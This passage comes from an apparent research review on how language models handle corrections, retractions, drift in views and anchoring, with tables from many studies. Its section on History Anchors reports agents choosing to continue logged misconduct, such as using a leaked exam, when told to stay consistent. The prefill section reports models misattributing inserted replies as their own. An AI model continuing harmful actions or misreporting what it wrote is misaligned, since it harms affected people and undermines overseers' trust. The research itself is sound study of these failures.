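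Whether the model takes back a mistake depends partly on whether it keeps writing after the answer. On the questions about jobs and birthplaces, Llama ended its sentence immediately after the answer 74% of the time. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the answer, so that the sentence had to continue, the share of mistakes Llama took back rose from 26% to 57%. On the questions about children, that share stayed at about 14%.

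With the added "is", they also copied parts of the steered computation into an unsteered run. Copying the attention weights raised the share of mistakes the model took back only from 57% to 59%, whereas copying the values stored for the end of the answer raised it to 98%. Retraction therefore depended far more on what the model had stored about its answer than on how strongly it attended to that answer.

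Training can make a model retract more of its wrong answers. After training on labelled examples, Llama retracted 85% of its wrong answers about jobs and birthplaces and 90% of those about children, and the probes tracked the truth of its answers more closely. But about a fifth of the job and birthplace answers it retracted were correct.

Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often interrupt themselves to reconsider, so these low rates probably don't apply to them. The experiment shows how easily an unnoticed mistake stays in the conversation. No one told the models they were wrong, so the experiment didn't test how they would respond to a user's correction.

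### Views that shift as the context grows

A model can also move away from its original position without making any identifiable mistake. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade them with factual information, the figures rose to 72.7% and 27.2%.

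Reading had a smaller effect. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions after reading long political texts, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) reports that the models' views moved towards the texts' positions, which would not happen if they were answering at random.

These figures measure drift, since nobody corrected the models or asked them to return to their first view. Some of the change may be reasonable, because an argument can be a good reason to change one's mind. In the debates, each model also made its own arguments, and the experiment doesn't separate their influence from the influence of the opponent's arguments.

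Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which their choice of tool implied a view. After the debates, these choices had changed in about 40% of cases for both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which was more than Claude's stated views had changed and less than GPT-5's. In longer attempts at persuasion, stated views changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation got longer.

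### Continuing a harmful course of action

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested whether an agent carries on with harmful behaviour shown in its log, as it should if earlier behaviour always served as an example to follow. The study used 17 models and 100 short scenarios. Each scenario lists three harmful actions already taken, such as buying a leaked exam paper and using it to plan revision. The model then chooses one of four next steps. Two continue the misconduct or make it worse, and two report it or pause for someone else to review it.

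| Model | Harmful choices under a neutral instruction | With an added demand for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |

A history of harmful actions does not always lead a model to continue them. Under the neutral instruction, six of the 17 models never chose a harmful step, even though nobody told them that the earlier actions were wrong. Other models did continue, but Gemini's choices also depended on the order of the options. Its rate of harmful choices fell from 76% to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado rearranged the options.

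The second column shows the results when the instructions also required the model to act consistently with its past conduct. Most of the leading models then chose a harmful step nearly every time. The consistency requirement alone did not cause this, since no model chose a harmful step in more than 8% of scenarios after a log of three harmless actions. With the requirement in place, one earlier harmful action was enough to change Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's behaviour, whereas GPT-5.5 chose a harmful step at most 3% of the time after one and 76% of the time after two.

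This reversal is partly due to obedience, since the demand was an active instruction and gave the log an authority it did not have by itself. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that the skill of following examples in the context, which makes large models useful as agents, also makes them more susceptible. That would explain why the smaller Claude and GPT-5 models mostly resisted. He tested only one wording of the demand, so it is unclear whether a milder instruction to keep to an agreed plan would have a similar effect.

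The individual figures are less certain than the overall pattern. Each model answered each scenario once, with reasoning switched off where possible. Opus 4.7 made harmful choices in 91% of scenarios in the main test but about 70% in a second test with apparently the same conditions. The models also only had to name their choice, not carry it out.

### Do models recognise their own words?

Rodríguez Salgado wrote the logs himself, so a model might reject a harmful history because it detects that someone else wrote it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models detect when researchers have written or altered the assistant's side of a conversation.

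One study asked models about harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. In one test, the researchers inserted a reply in which the assistant chose the other option, and the user then asked for a final answer. Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference about a third of the time and otherwise kept the inserted answer. It seldom seemed to recognise that it had not written the reply. In 28% of all cases, it returned to its own preference but, when asked, said the inserted reply was its own.

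Across the models, whether a model returned to its usual answer depended strongly on whether the inserted text contradicted its preference, while whether it recognised the text as inserted depended more on the text's style. A model can therefore abandon an earlier answer because it conflicts with a firm preference, without recognising that the answer was inserted. This fits the user-pressure experiments, where models had more trouble recovering on questions they already could not answer reliably.

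Wang and colleagues also used histories in which an agent had already taken seriously harmful actions. When they asked afterwards who had written the earlier messages, Opus 4.5 denied writing them in 88% of cases. The researchers could not tell whether the model recognised that the messages were not its own, because they had no harmful histories it had really produced for comparison. The related Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful programming work.

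In a further test, Wang and colleagues replaced a reply in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models only to continue. Almost none of the continuations mentioned anything wrong with the earlier reply, and the few that did came from Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A user who watches for such remarks will therefore miss most cases in which a model has dropped an earlier position or is still following one it never took.

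Some of the recognition that Wang and colleagues did find depended on accidental clues. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in the messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign that the messages were not its own, and removing them changed how often it denied writing them. Experiments with invented histories, including Rodríguez Salgado's, may therefore give different results from experiments with logs that the model produced.

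## Corrections that remove too much

Most of the failures described so far leave too much of the old content in force, but a model can also give up something that the correction did not touch. Suppose a colleague's email and a shared calendar both put a meeting on Thursday. The user then writes, "Disregard the email, it was about a different meeting." The calendar entry still puts the meeting on Thursday, but the assistant replies that it no longer knows the day.

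The user's message withdraws support for a conclusion, as a debriefing does when it tells people that the feedback they received was false. People who go on judging their ability by that feedback keep a conclusion that has lost its only support, whereas the assistant drops a conclusion that still has some support.

### When a conclusion should survive

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described truth maintenance systems, programs that record the reasons for each of their beliefs. When someone withdraws a premise, the program finds the beliefs that depended on it and drops only those left without a complete reason.

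Suppose the program is given the facts that Anne is blue and that Anne is kind, along with rules saying that blue people are quiet and that kind people are quiet. It can then derive "Anne is quiet" in two ways. If someone withdraws "Anne is blue", the program can still derive it from "Anne is kind". If someone withdraws "Anne is kind" as well, the program can no longer derive that Anne is quiet, but it does not conclude that she is noisy, so whether she is quiet becomes unknown.

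In the standard logical theory, described in the encyclopedia entry *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), contraction removes a statement from a set of beliefs, while revision adds a statement and removes whatever would contradict it. Withdrawing "Anne is kind" calls for a contraction, and asserting "Anne is not kind" calls for a revision. A contraction should also remove as few other beliefs as possible.

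### Choosing a candidate

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests whether models meet this standard. In its simplest task, a model has to choose the candidate with priority or, if there is none, the one with the highest score. Candidate A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority. The model answers B. The user then writes, "Withdraw 'B has priority'", and repeats the question. B still has the highest score, so the answer should stay the same. In the other half of the cases, B and a lower-scoring rival swap scores, so the rival has the highest score and the answer should change.

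The withdrawal leaves open whether B has priority. The task treats B as having no priority when nobody asserts that it does, and the expected change of answer depends on this convention. The convention doesn't matter in the cases where B should win, because B has the highest score and wins with or without priority.

Ten open-weight models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, each answered 2,000 of these questions. The models were almost always right before the withdrawal. Afterwards, average accuracy was 93.1% when the answer should have changed and only 46.7% when it should have stayed the same. The table also shows results for when the models gave a brief reason before answering.

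| Model | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, with a reason | Should change, with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.4% | 87.5% | 13.4% | 99.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.2% | 98.9% | 60.6% | 99.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 92.6% | 9.0% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.1% | 96.8% | 94.3% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.2% | 100% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.1% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.8% | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |
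| Gemma-3-4B | 61.7% | 55.8% | 97.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.2% | 99.9% | 86.0% | 99.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 89.3% | 99.7% | 93.4% | 99.8% |

Hardly any of these models were near the 46.7% average, since some nearly always kept the right answer and others nearly always dropped it. The largest Qwen and Gemma models did best within their families, but Qwen3-14B did worse than Qwen3-4B, and Llama-3.1-8B slightly outperformed Gemma-3-27B.

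Most of the models can evidently compare three numbers, since they did so well when the answer should change. Their errors look more like a failure to consider B at all. A model that excluded B and chose the better of the other two would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second, and OLMo-3-7B came very close to those scores.

### Locations and logical conclusions

Park and colleagues adapted three existing question sets in the same way. In bAbI, the task is to work out where someone is from short reports of people's movements. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, the task is to determine whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises.

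| Task | Before withdrawal | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, with a reason | Should change, with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

The pattern reverses on bAbI when models answer directly. If Mary moved to the kitchen and then to the garden, and the user withdraws the second report, the answer should go back to "kitchen". Models got this right less often than they kept "garden" after the user withdrew an irrelevant report. Four of the ten models, including Qwen3-14B, account for the reversal. Qwen3-14B wrongly gave up B in 83% of the candidate cases, yet on bAbI it changed its answer correctly only 56% of the time, so whether it drops too much or too little depends on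 the task.

The FOLIO results look like the candidate results but are harder to interpret. The correct answer is always "true" or "false" before the withdrawal, and if it should change, it always changes to "unknown". A model that wrongly answers "unknown" at first and then repeats that answer will therefore appear to have revised correctly. This probably explains why average accuracy rose from 63.1% before the withdrawal to 81.3% after it. Gemma-3-4B was right in 89.8% of the cases that should change and 7.2% of those that should stay, roughly what a model would score by nearly always answering "unknown".

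The FOLIO test questions are also variations on only 24 original problems. In the published example of an answer that should stay the same, the user withdraws the premise that Anna is a teacher, which is irrelevant to the conclusion that Milo is an animal. A model that gives up the conclusion there makes a mistake, but not by overlooking a second reason for it. The candidate task is much better at isolating that kind of oversight.

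Even the candidate task lacks a proper baseline, because the initial question only requires the model to find the candidate with priority, while the final question requires it to compare scores. A proper baseline would give the same model the scores without mentioning a priority.

### Giving a reason before answering

Brief reasoning raised average accuracy on the candidates that should stay from 46.7% to 74.5%, and also helped on the other three tasks. But it did little for Mistral-7B and pushed Gemma-3-4B towards the opposite error. With reasoning, Gemma-3-4B kept B in 97.5% of the cases where it should, but found the new winner in only 43.2% of the others.

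The models' written reasons show how some of the errors arise. In one case, the user withdraws candidate S's priority, but S still has the highest score, 837. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B both chose candidate X for having "the highest score at 774". They applied the right rule but left S out of the comparison, as if the user had withdrawn the candidate instead of the priority. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B included S and answered correctly.

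In a ProofWriter case, Qwen3-32B wrote that "the statement cannot be derived" and then answered "false" instead of "unknown", so it treated missing support as a denial. Park and colleagues chose both cases because many models got them wrong, so the cases illustrate the errors but don't show how common each one is.

### Reassessment instructions and training

Telling models to reconsider helped much less. Park and colleagues gave five of the models instructions such as "Keep the previous answer if it is still supported" between the withdrawal and the repeated question. Instructions to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points across the four tasks when the original answer should stay. General advice to answer carefully raised it by 1.4 points.

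On the candidate task alone, the gains were 8.6 and 7.0 points, so most of the benefit there did not depend on explaining what a withdrawal means. These small gains are uncertain because the researchers generated the first answers separately for the comparison without instructions.

Training had a much larger effect. Park and colleagues trained the same five models on either 1,000 candidate examples or 500 examples of one of the other tasks. Each set included both kinds of case. The table gives average accuracy on answers that should stay the same.

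| Task | Before training | After training on that task | After training on candidates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 54.9% | 99.4% | not applicable |
| bAbI | 68.1% | 99.6% | 74.0% |
| FOLIO | 20.6% | 56.7% | 26.6% |
| ProofWriter | 24.2% | 77.4% | 26.2% |

The models may have learned less than the middle column suggests. After a withdrawal in the candidate task, the right answer is always the highest score, so a model can succeed by picking that number whatever the user withdrew. This shortcut would not help with logical conclusions, where the gains from candidate training were small. On FOLIO, candidate training also lowered accuracy by 3.6 points when the answer should change, so part of the gain may come from models keeping their first answer more often.

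### Why blocking attention does not explain the errors

Park and colleagues tested which earlier text the models relied on by blocking attention from the last position of the prompt to either the original evidence or the model's first answer. On candidates that should stay, blocking the evidence lowered average accuracy by 12.3 points, while blocking the first answer raised it by 0.9 points.

The small average effect of blocking the first answer hides large effects in opposite directions. Blocking it raised accuracy by 22.2 points in Qwen3-4B and lowered it by 17.9 in Gemma-3-4B. The block also covered only one position. Information about the evidence and the first answer could still reach the output through the withdrawal message and the repeated question, much as old values did through later text in several of Ding's models. The blocked and unblocked runs also used different software and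 separately generated conversations. The results show that some models are sensitive to losing direct access to earlier text, but they don't show how any model determines whether a conclusion still holds.

### A problem for the simple account of persistence

The withdrawal clearly affected the models, but its effect seems to have spread from B's priority to B itself. If old content simply persisted, the models should have done best on the candidates that should stay. For these candidates, the withdrawn priority and the model's own first answer both favour B, so a model that ignored the withdrawal would have been right every time.

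The candidate errors resemble the mistakes about boxes that Tang and colleagues traced to a removal mark that wasn't tied to a particular box. They could have a similar cause, although the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models.

The model therefore has to work out which statement a correction cancels, and then what follows from everything else, rather than only giving earlier content less weight.

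### Tests that reward switching

A test cannot detect this problem if it includes only cases where the answer should change. On those cases, OLMo-3-7B scores 98.9%, slightly higher than Llama-3.1-8B at 96.8%. When the answer should stay the same in half of the cases, OLMo-3-7B scores 49.5% and Llama-3.1-8B scores 94.0%.

Some earlier tests of belief revision have this weakness. *ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona) adds and removes facts and rules over several turns, but Park and colleagues point out that a removal there always changes the answer. In *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026), removing support always makes the correct answer "uncertain". The smallest model tested, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "uncertain" to every revised question, so it got all the support-removal questions right. Dhanda noticed the problem and reports such abstentions separately.

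The larger Qwen3-4B made the opposite error and answered none of Dhanda's support-removal questions correctly. The evaluation had only 20 questions across all types, but Park and colleagues also found that this model rarely changed its answer correctly on ProofWriter (15.4%), the dataset Dhanda took these questions from.

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) tests cases where a model should revise its conclusion and cases where it should keep it, though it adds premises instead of withdrawing them. In one example, a model first reads that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. If it then reads that she will study there if the library stays open, it should become less sure that she will, because the library might close. If it reads instead that she will study there if she has textbooks to read, it should keep its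 conclusion, because the essay is still reason enough. Across about 30 models, those that were good at updating their conclusions were often worse at keeping them when they should.

### Both errors in the same models

Newer studies confirm that models can both retain retracted information and abandon beliefs that new evidence does not affect. *AGM-Bench* tested seven leading models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 2,400 artificial reasoning problems and found both errors after repeated changes. The two reasoning models handled single changes better than standard chat models but got worse faster as the changes accumulated.

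The form of the new evidence may affect which error occurs. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) gave nine models facts that supported or defeated a conclusion, using invented words so that the models could not rely on what they learned in training. Nearly all the models handled supporting facts better than defeating ones. Several correctly said that a new fact weakened the conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway. These models changed too little when they received evidence against a conclusion, whereas many models in the candidate task changed too readily when they lost evidence for one.

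*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two errors separately and tried to reduce both. Models had to list every hypothesis that fitted the evidence, either about a hidden number rule or about a fault in an electrical circuit. The correct list stayed the same when new evidence was redundant and changed when a correction replaced an earlier observation. On the number rules, Qwen3.5-9B failed in 47% of the cases with redundant evidence and 60% of the cases with a correction, where a case counted as a failure if any of three attempts was wrong. Giving the model instructions on how to track the evidence made both rates slightly worse.

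Training with rewards for correct lists reduced the failure rates to 6% and 8%. On the circuit problems, which this training did not include, failures fell from 43% to 20% when the list should stay and from 63% to 21% when it should change. This transfer was much larger than Park and colleagues found, perhaps because both puzzles require a list of the hypotheses that still fit. Xu and colleagues did not test whether a model keeps a conclusion after one of the reasons for it is removed, so their result does not show that the same training would stop a model from dropping candidate B.

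## How closely language models match people

Park and colleagues found that many models gave up too much after information was withdrawn. The continued influence effect is the opposite error, continuing to rely on information that should have lost its influence.

A wrong answer after a correction is not enough. Going by the human research, four things should hold for the same model and the same false claim:

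1. When asked, the model can say what the correction was.
2. It still uses the false information to answer indirect questions.
3. It does so more than after a text that only mentions the same things.
4. A replacement reduces this use more than a bare retraction does.

No published experiment on language models seems to have tested all four together.

### Knowing about a correction and using it

The first criterion is well supported for rules, since Varshney and Yadav's trained model accurately listed the withdrawn rules while still following some of them. Experiments on false claims and outdated values provide less evidence because most measure only the model's answers after the correction.

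They also tend to ask directly for the corrected item, such as the day of the meeting. Few readers of the warehouse story named the retracted cause when asked directly what the cause was, so a model that still answers "Thursday" is making a more basic mistake than most of those readers did. A model that correctly answers "Monday" could still be relying on Thursday when it answers other questions.

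An uncorrected false statement can affect a model's answers even to indirectly related questions. In *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns*, Bian, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave three models texts containing claims such as "water itself is highly toxic". Without these texts, ChatGPT answered over 95% of the questions correctly. With them, its accuracy was 33% on direct questions, 47% on questions one step removed (do people want to drink water when thirsty?) and 53% on more distant ones (did life start in water?). Accuracy may have fallen partly because the model treated the text as a premise it was supposed to accept.

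*Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) added an instruction to correct any misinformation in the question. The models could answer the original questions, but they corrected the misinformation only 48% of the time and followed it 31% of the time. The instruction did not identify the false statement, so the models may have missed it in some cases.

The closest match to the human split between memory and inference comes from a training experiment. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Each model then answered yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities, and a fixed program used the answers to pick a card from a board of eight. After training on true statements, the models gave the right capital again, but the decisions based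 on their answers did not recover. This resembles a reader who remembers the retraction and still blames the gas cylinders. However, the falsehood and the correction both changed the model's parameters rather than appearing in its context, so the result may not hold for corrections in a conversation.

### Controls and replacements

Research on models does well on the third criterion. Ding and Shnaidman both found more influence than mere mention would produce, although they measured it with direct questions.

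On the fourth criterion, no study seems to have directly compared a retraction with a replacement for the same false claim in a conversation. Zhu's reminder worked better when it told the model which functions to define, and Shnaidman's block of evidence containing the right answer worked much better than a request to ignore the claim. Both results agree with the human research, where the leading explanation is that a replacement fills a gap in the story. But the results in models could have a simpler cause, since a replacement also puts the right answer into the context, where the model can copy it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need questions that the replacement doesn't answer word for word.

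*Negation Neglect* describes models trained further on documents that told an invented story, such as Ed Sheeran winning the Olympic 100 metres, and repeatedly warned that it was false. Across a set of such claims, Qwen3.5-397B's rate of expressed belief rose from 2.5% to 88.6% after this training. Naming the real winner in the documents reduced belief only to a limited extent, according to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*. When the same documents were in the context instead, the models identified the claims as false. A denial that works in context can therefore fail in training, so results from one setting are weak evidence about the other.

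### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have tested language models on the warehouse story, or a similar one, with the comparison groups that psychologists use. Repeating the original experiment would be risky, because models' training data probably includes descriptions of it and its result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which ran classic psychology experiments on models, reports that some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment.

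Recognising the research does not always change a model's answers. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) studied illusions about how long events last. Qwen3-32B's written reasoning referred to psychological research in 38.6% of cases, without being asked to. The model chose the option that fits the illusion 80.7% of the time in those cases and 81.7% in the others. New stories, such as the one about a flooded museum outlined in the table, would still be safer.

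| Version | Early report | Later report |
|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | no cause given | no correction |
| Mention only | a cleaner at the hotel next door once left a tap running | no correction |
| False claim | a cleaner at the museum left a tap running | no correction |
| Retraction | a cleaner at the museum left a tap running | all the museum's taps were off |
| Replacement | a cleaner at the museum left a tap running | all the taps were off, and a frozen pipe had burst |

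The model would then answer indirect questions, such as what the museum should change to prevent another flood. Someone who does not know which version the model read would count the answers that blame the cleaner. Experimenters would ask about the correction in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question could not remind the model of the retraction. They can't do this with people, who have to answer all the questions in some order.

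The model would show the effect if it reported the correction accurately but still blamed the cleaner more often after the retraction than in the baseline and mention-only versions. It would also have to blame the cleaner less often after the replacement than after the retraction. The experiment would need many stories, because a thousand runs of one story show only how the model handles that story. It should also include people who can reread the text, because a model can attend to the retraction while it answers, whereas participants in the warehouse experiments could not turn back to earlier messages.

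### Telling a model to ignore something

There is more research on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a recently seen number. An instruction to disregard the number is a reset instruction, so these studies are relevant to one kind of correction.

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o forecasting questions with either a low or a high hint. The answers moved in the direction of the hint in 151 of 162 comparisons, and telling the models to ignore the hint did not eliminate the effect. But some of the hints were informative, such as a share's highest price the previous week, so part of the movement was sensible.

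Anchoring is easier to isolate when the earlier score is random. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, they told the models that the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, drawn at random from the range below 4. Seven of the models gave lower grades in this condition. The average drop was 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B.

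A warning to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the drop for GPT-4.1 on one summary, which was 0.43 without the warning and 0.46 with it. The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three categories and the prompt included a wrong label. Without the warning, the label reduced accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the label was there, but the model still switched from the right answer to the wrong label in 7 of 163 cases, compared with 17 of 167 without the warning.

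An instruction can also reduce a bias but leave the model further from its clean baseline. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) used 65 decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Some prompts gave the person's race and gender, and the baseline prompts left them out. The table shows the average absolute change from the baseline in the log odds of "yes".

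| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions mostly reduced the differences between groups, but they also made both models more likely to say yes to everyone. A test that compared only the groups would have shown an improvement and missed this side effect. An experimenter who checked only whether a model still favoured the false answer after a correction could miss side effects in the same way.

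Newer models may overcorrect when told to set information aside. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models for hindsight bias, the human tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. Models estimated how likely an outcome was in an everyday situation. In separate prompts, they were told that it had happened and instructed to set this aside and predict "from the situation alone". Unlike people, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave lower estimates on average when they knew the outcome than when they didn't. Based on the statistical bounds, the drop was at least 1.2 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.8 for Sonnet.

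When Jhang left out the instruction to set the outcome aside, Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 points higher, which would fit overcorrection. But the initial estimates were noisy, the questions were publicly available, and Jhang does not identify a cause.

### Simulated jurors and judges

Judges tell jurors to disregard certain evidence, but no study seems to have tested this instruction on simulated jurors. The closest in subject is Wu's *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), in which twenty models played jurors with various backgrounds in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. Depending on the model, the statement left the severity of the verdict unchanged in 68% to 86% of decisions. Wu compares this with research in which most human jurors kept to their first impression.

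The comparison is weak. As Wu describes the set-up, the model decides each case once with the statement and once without it, so it never forms an early impression that it could hold on to after hearing the defendant. The statements seldom changed the verdict, but that could be because they added little to the evidence. The prompt also tells the jurors to consider all the material, including the statement, which is the opposite of an instruction to disregard it.

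In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The judges were more favourable to a defendant whom the documents portrayed sympathetically, although the portrayal was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o was not, and neither were law students who had taken part in an earlier version of the experiment. Nobody told GPT-4o to ignore the sympathetic details, so the experiment shows that it resisted irrelevant information, but not whether it could correct for such information after being influenced by it.

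### A memory effect found in some models

Even a well-designed replication might give different results for different models. *Negation-Induced Forgetting in LLMs* (Capuano, Boschert and Kaup, 2025) studies an effect in which people who correctly deny a false detail later recall less about the event than people who confirm a true one. For example, someone who saw a guest drink white wine and answers "no" when asked if the guest drank red wine is more likely to forget the wine altogether.

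Capuano and colleagues gave models a 62-sentence story about two students, Montse and Jordi. The models labelled statements about the story as true or false, usually did an unrelated programming task, and then recalled as much of the story as they could.

| Model | Conversations | Worse recall after a denial? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 40 | yes (p = .03) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | slightly (p = .058) |
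| Llama-3-70B | 100 | no (p = .92) |

The two later models recalled almost everything, which left little room for an effect to appear. Repetition, rather than forgetting, may explain the positive result in ChatGPT-3.5. A true statement repeats a fact from the story, which may have helped the model recall it, while a false statement attaches the fact to the wrong student. The programming task made no detectable difference to the effect in that model.

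Other memory effects seem to be more widespread. People find it harder to retrieve a fact about something when they have learned many other facts about it, and *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in models. This pattern resembles the way old values interfere with the newest one.

### Similar errors, different causes

Forgetting is one explanation for why corrections fail in people, but it does not apply to a model while the correction remains in its context. No time passes for the model between messages, so a delay matters only if it adds text. Zhu detected no effect of further messages after a revocation. Something closer to human forgetting happens when software shortens the conversation or stores notes about it, and in doing so loses the correction but keeps the original claim.

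People may reject a correction because they distrust its source, and language models show a partly similar tendency. Bian and colleagues found that false claims influenced models more when written in the style of a research paper than in the style of a tweet, so models respond to signs of credibility. No experiment on models seems to have varied the credibility of the retraction, as psychologists have done with people.

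The best parallel is the idea that people keep their first account of events alongside the corrected one, as a model keeps its stored states for the original claim. But the similarity is loose, because the model's architecture guarantees that the states remain, whereas psychologists infer the two accounts from people's answers. Similar behaviour is also an unreliable sign of a shared cause, as the role of commas in Ding's comparison of models with people showed.

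### When some influence is reasonable

A model usually cannot check who is right, so how much a claim should still influence it after a correction depends on where the claim came from and who withdraws it.

The clean baseline is usually the right standard when users take back their own claims or rules, but it may not be when one person corrects another. If a hospital's records list a patient as allergic to penicillin and a relative tells the assistant that this is wrong, the assistant should still mention the possible allergy before recommending penicillin, even though its answer will then differ from the clean baseline. Also, when a user withdraws a true claim, a model that learned the fact in training should point out that the claim was true.

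There may still be good reason to believe a test result that a model has been told to disregard. But a reset instruction concerns what the model should use for this answer, so the clean baseline is again the right standard, regardless of how the model would respond if asked about the result itself.

It was partly reasonable for the graders in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment to follow the earlier score, because the prompt presented it as genuine. But a previous score of 1.0 should be a stronger warning than one of 3.9, and in a detailed test on one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 lowered its grade by about the same amount whichever score it saw. Relying on supplied information is also harder to justify when the model can check it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models caught fewer problems with outdated documents when a record wrongly stated that a document was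 in force.

### From small models to the leading ones

The largest effects in the research on corrections come from models with up to about 14 billion parameters, most of them released in 2024 or earlier. Jhang's experiment tested Qwen3-8B and newer models available in late 2026 on the same anchoring questions. The anchors were 1.5 times too high or too low, and the prompt said that an unrelated random number generator had produced them. On a scale where 0 means no influence and 1 means that estimates move as far as the anchors do, Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored close to 0.

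This probably exaggerates the difference in susceptibility. GPT-6.1 Sol appears to have been able to answer many of the questions correctly without the anchor, and a model that can do that doesn't need the anchor. More reliable recall of facts should also help a model recover from a false claim about the world, but not from an outdated meeting date or a revoked rule.

More capable models are not reliably less influenced by their context. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found milder anchoring in reasoning models, but in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted its grades far more than the small Llama-3.1-8B. Bian and colleagues found that successive GPT models up to ChatGPT became more responsive to opinions in the context.

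The kind of task seems to matter more. Newer models did very well when a few isolated facts changed or a user took back a mistaken claim, but Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 solved far fewer tasks when the user kept revising the request. Lingering influence from the earlier versions of the request explains only part of that difficulty.

The large effects that remain after corrections in small models are therefore a poor estimate of how often a leading model will get a single corrected fact wrong, but they are better evidence of what can go wrong when the old content has already shaped a plan, a program or a set of notes. Nobody seems to have measured how much probability the leading models of late 2026 still give a false claim after a user withdraws it. Companies seldom let outside researchers inspect these models' internal states, so it is unknown whether old values reach their answers by the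 routes Ding found in open-weight models.

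## What overseers can do when a correction is not enough

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy laboratory equipment for at most $10,000. The user says that the supplier's catalogue lists prices in dollars and adds, "Don't place any order until I approve it." The agent picks the items, agrees on a delivery date with the user, saves a budget in a spreadsheet and drafts an order for $9,800. Then the user notices that the prices are in euros, which puts the order over budget.

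By now the wrong assumption is in the user's message, the agent's calculations, the spreadsheet and the draft order. A correction addresses the message, and the agent has to work out how it affects the rest.

### Four possible repairs

| Repair | What it removes from the context | What the agent may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Append a correction | nothing | nothing |
| Add the right fact from a trusted source | nothing | nothing |
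| Replace the conversation with a compiled specification | the messages, including the wrong assumption | anything the specification omits, such as why the user rejected a cheaper microscope |
| Restart from a clean context | everything | the choice of items, the delivery date and the approval rule, unless the user repeats them |

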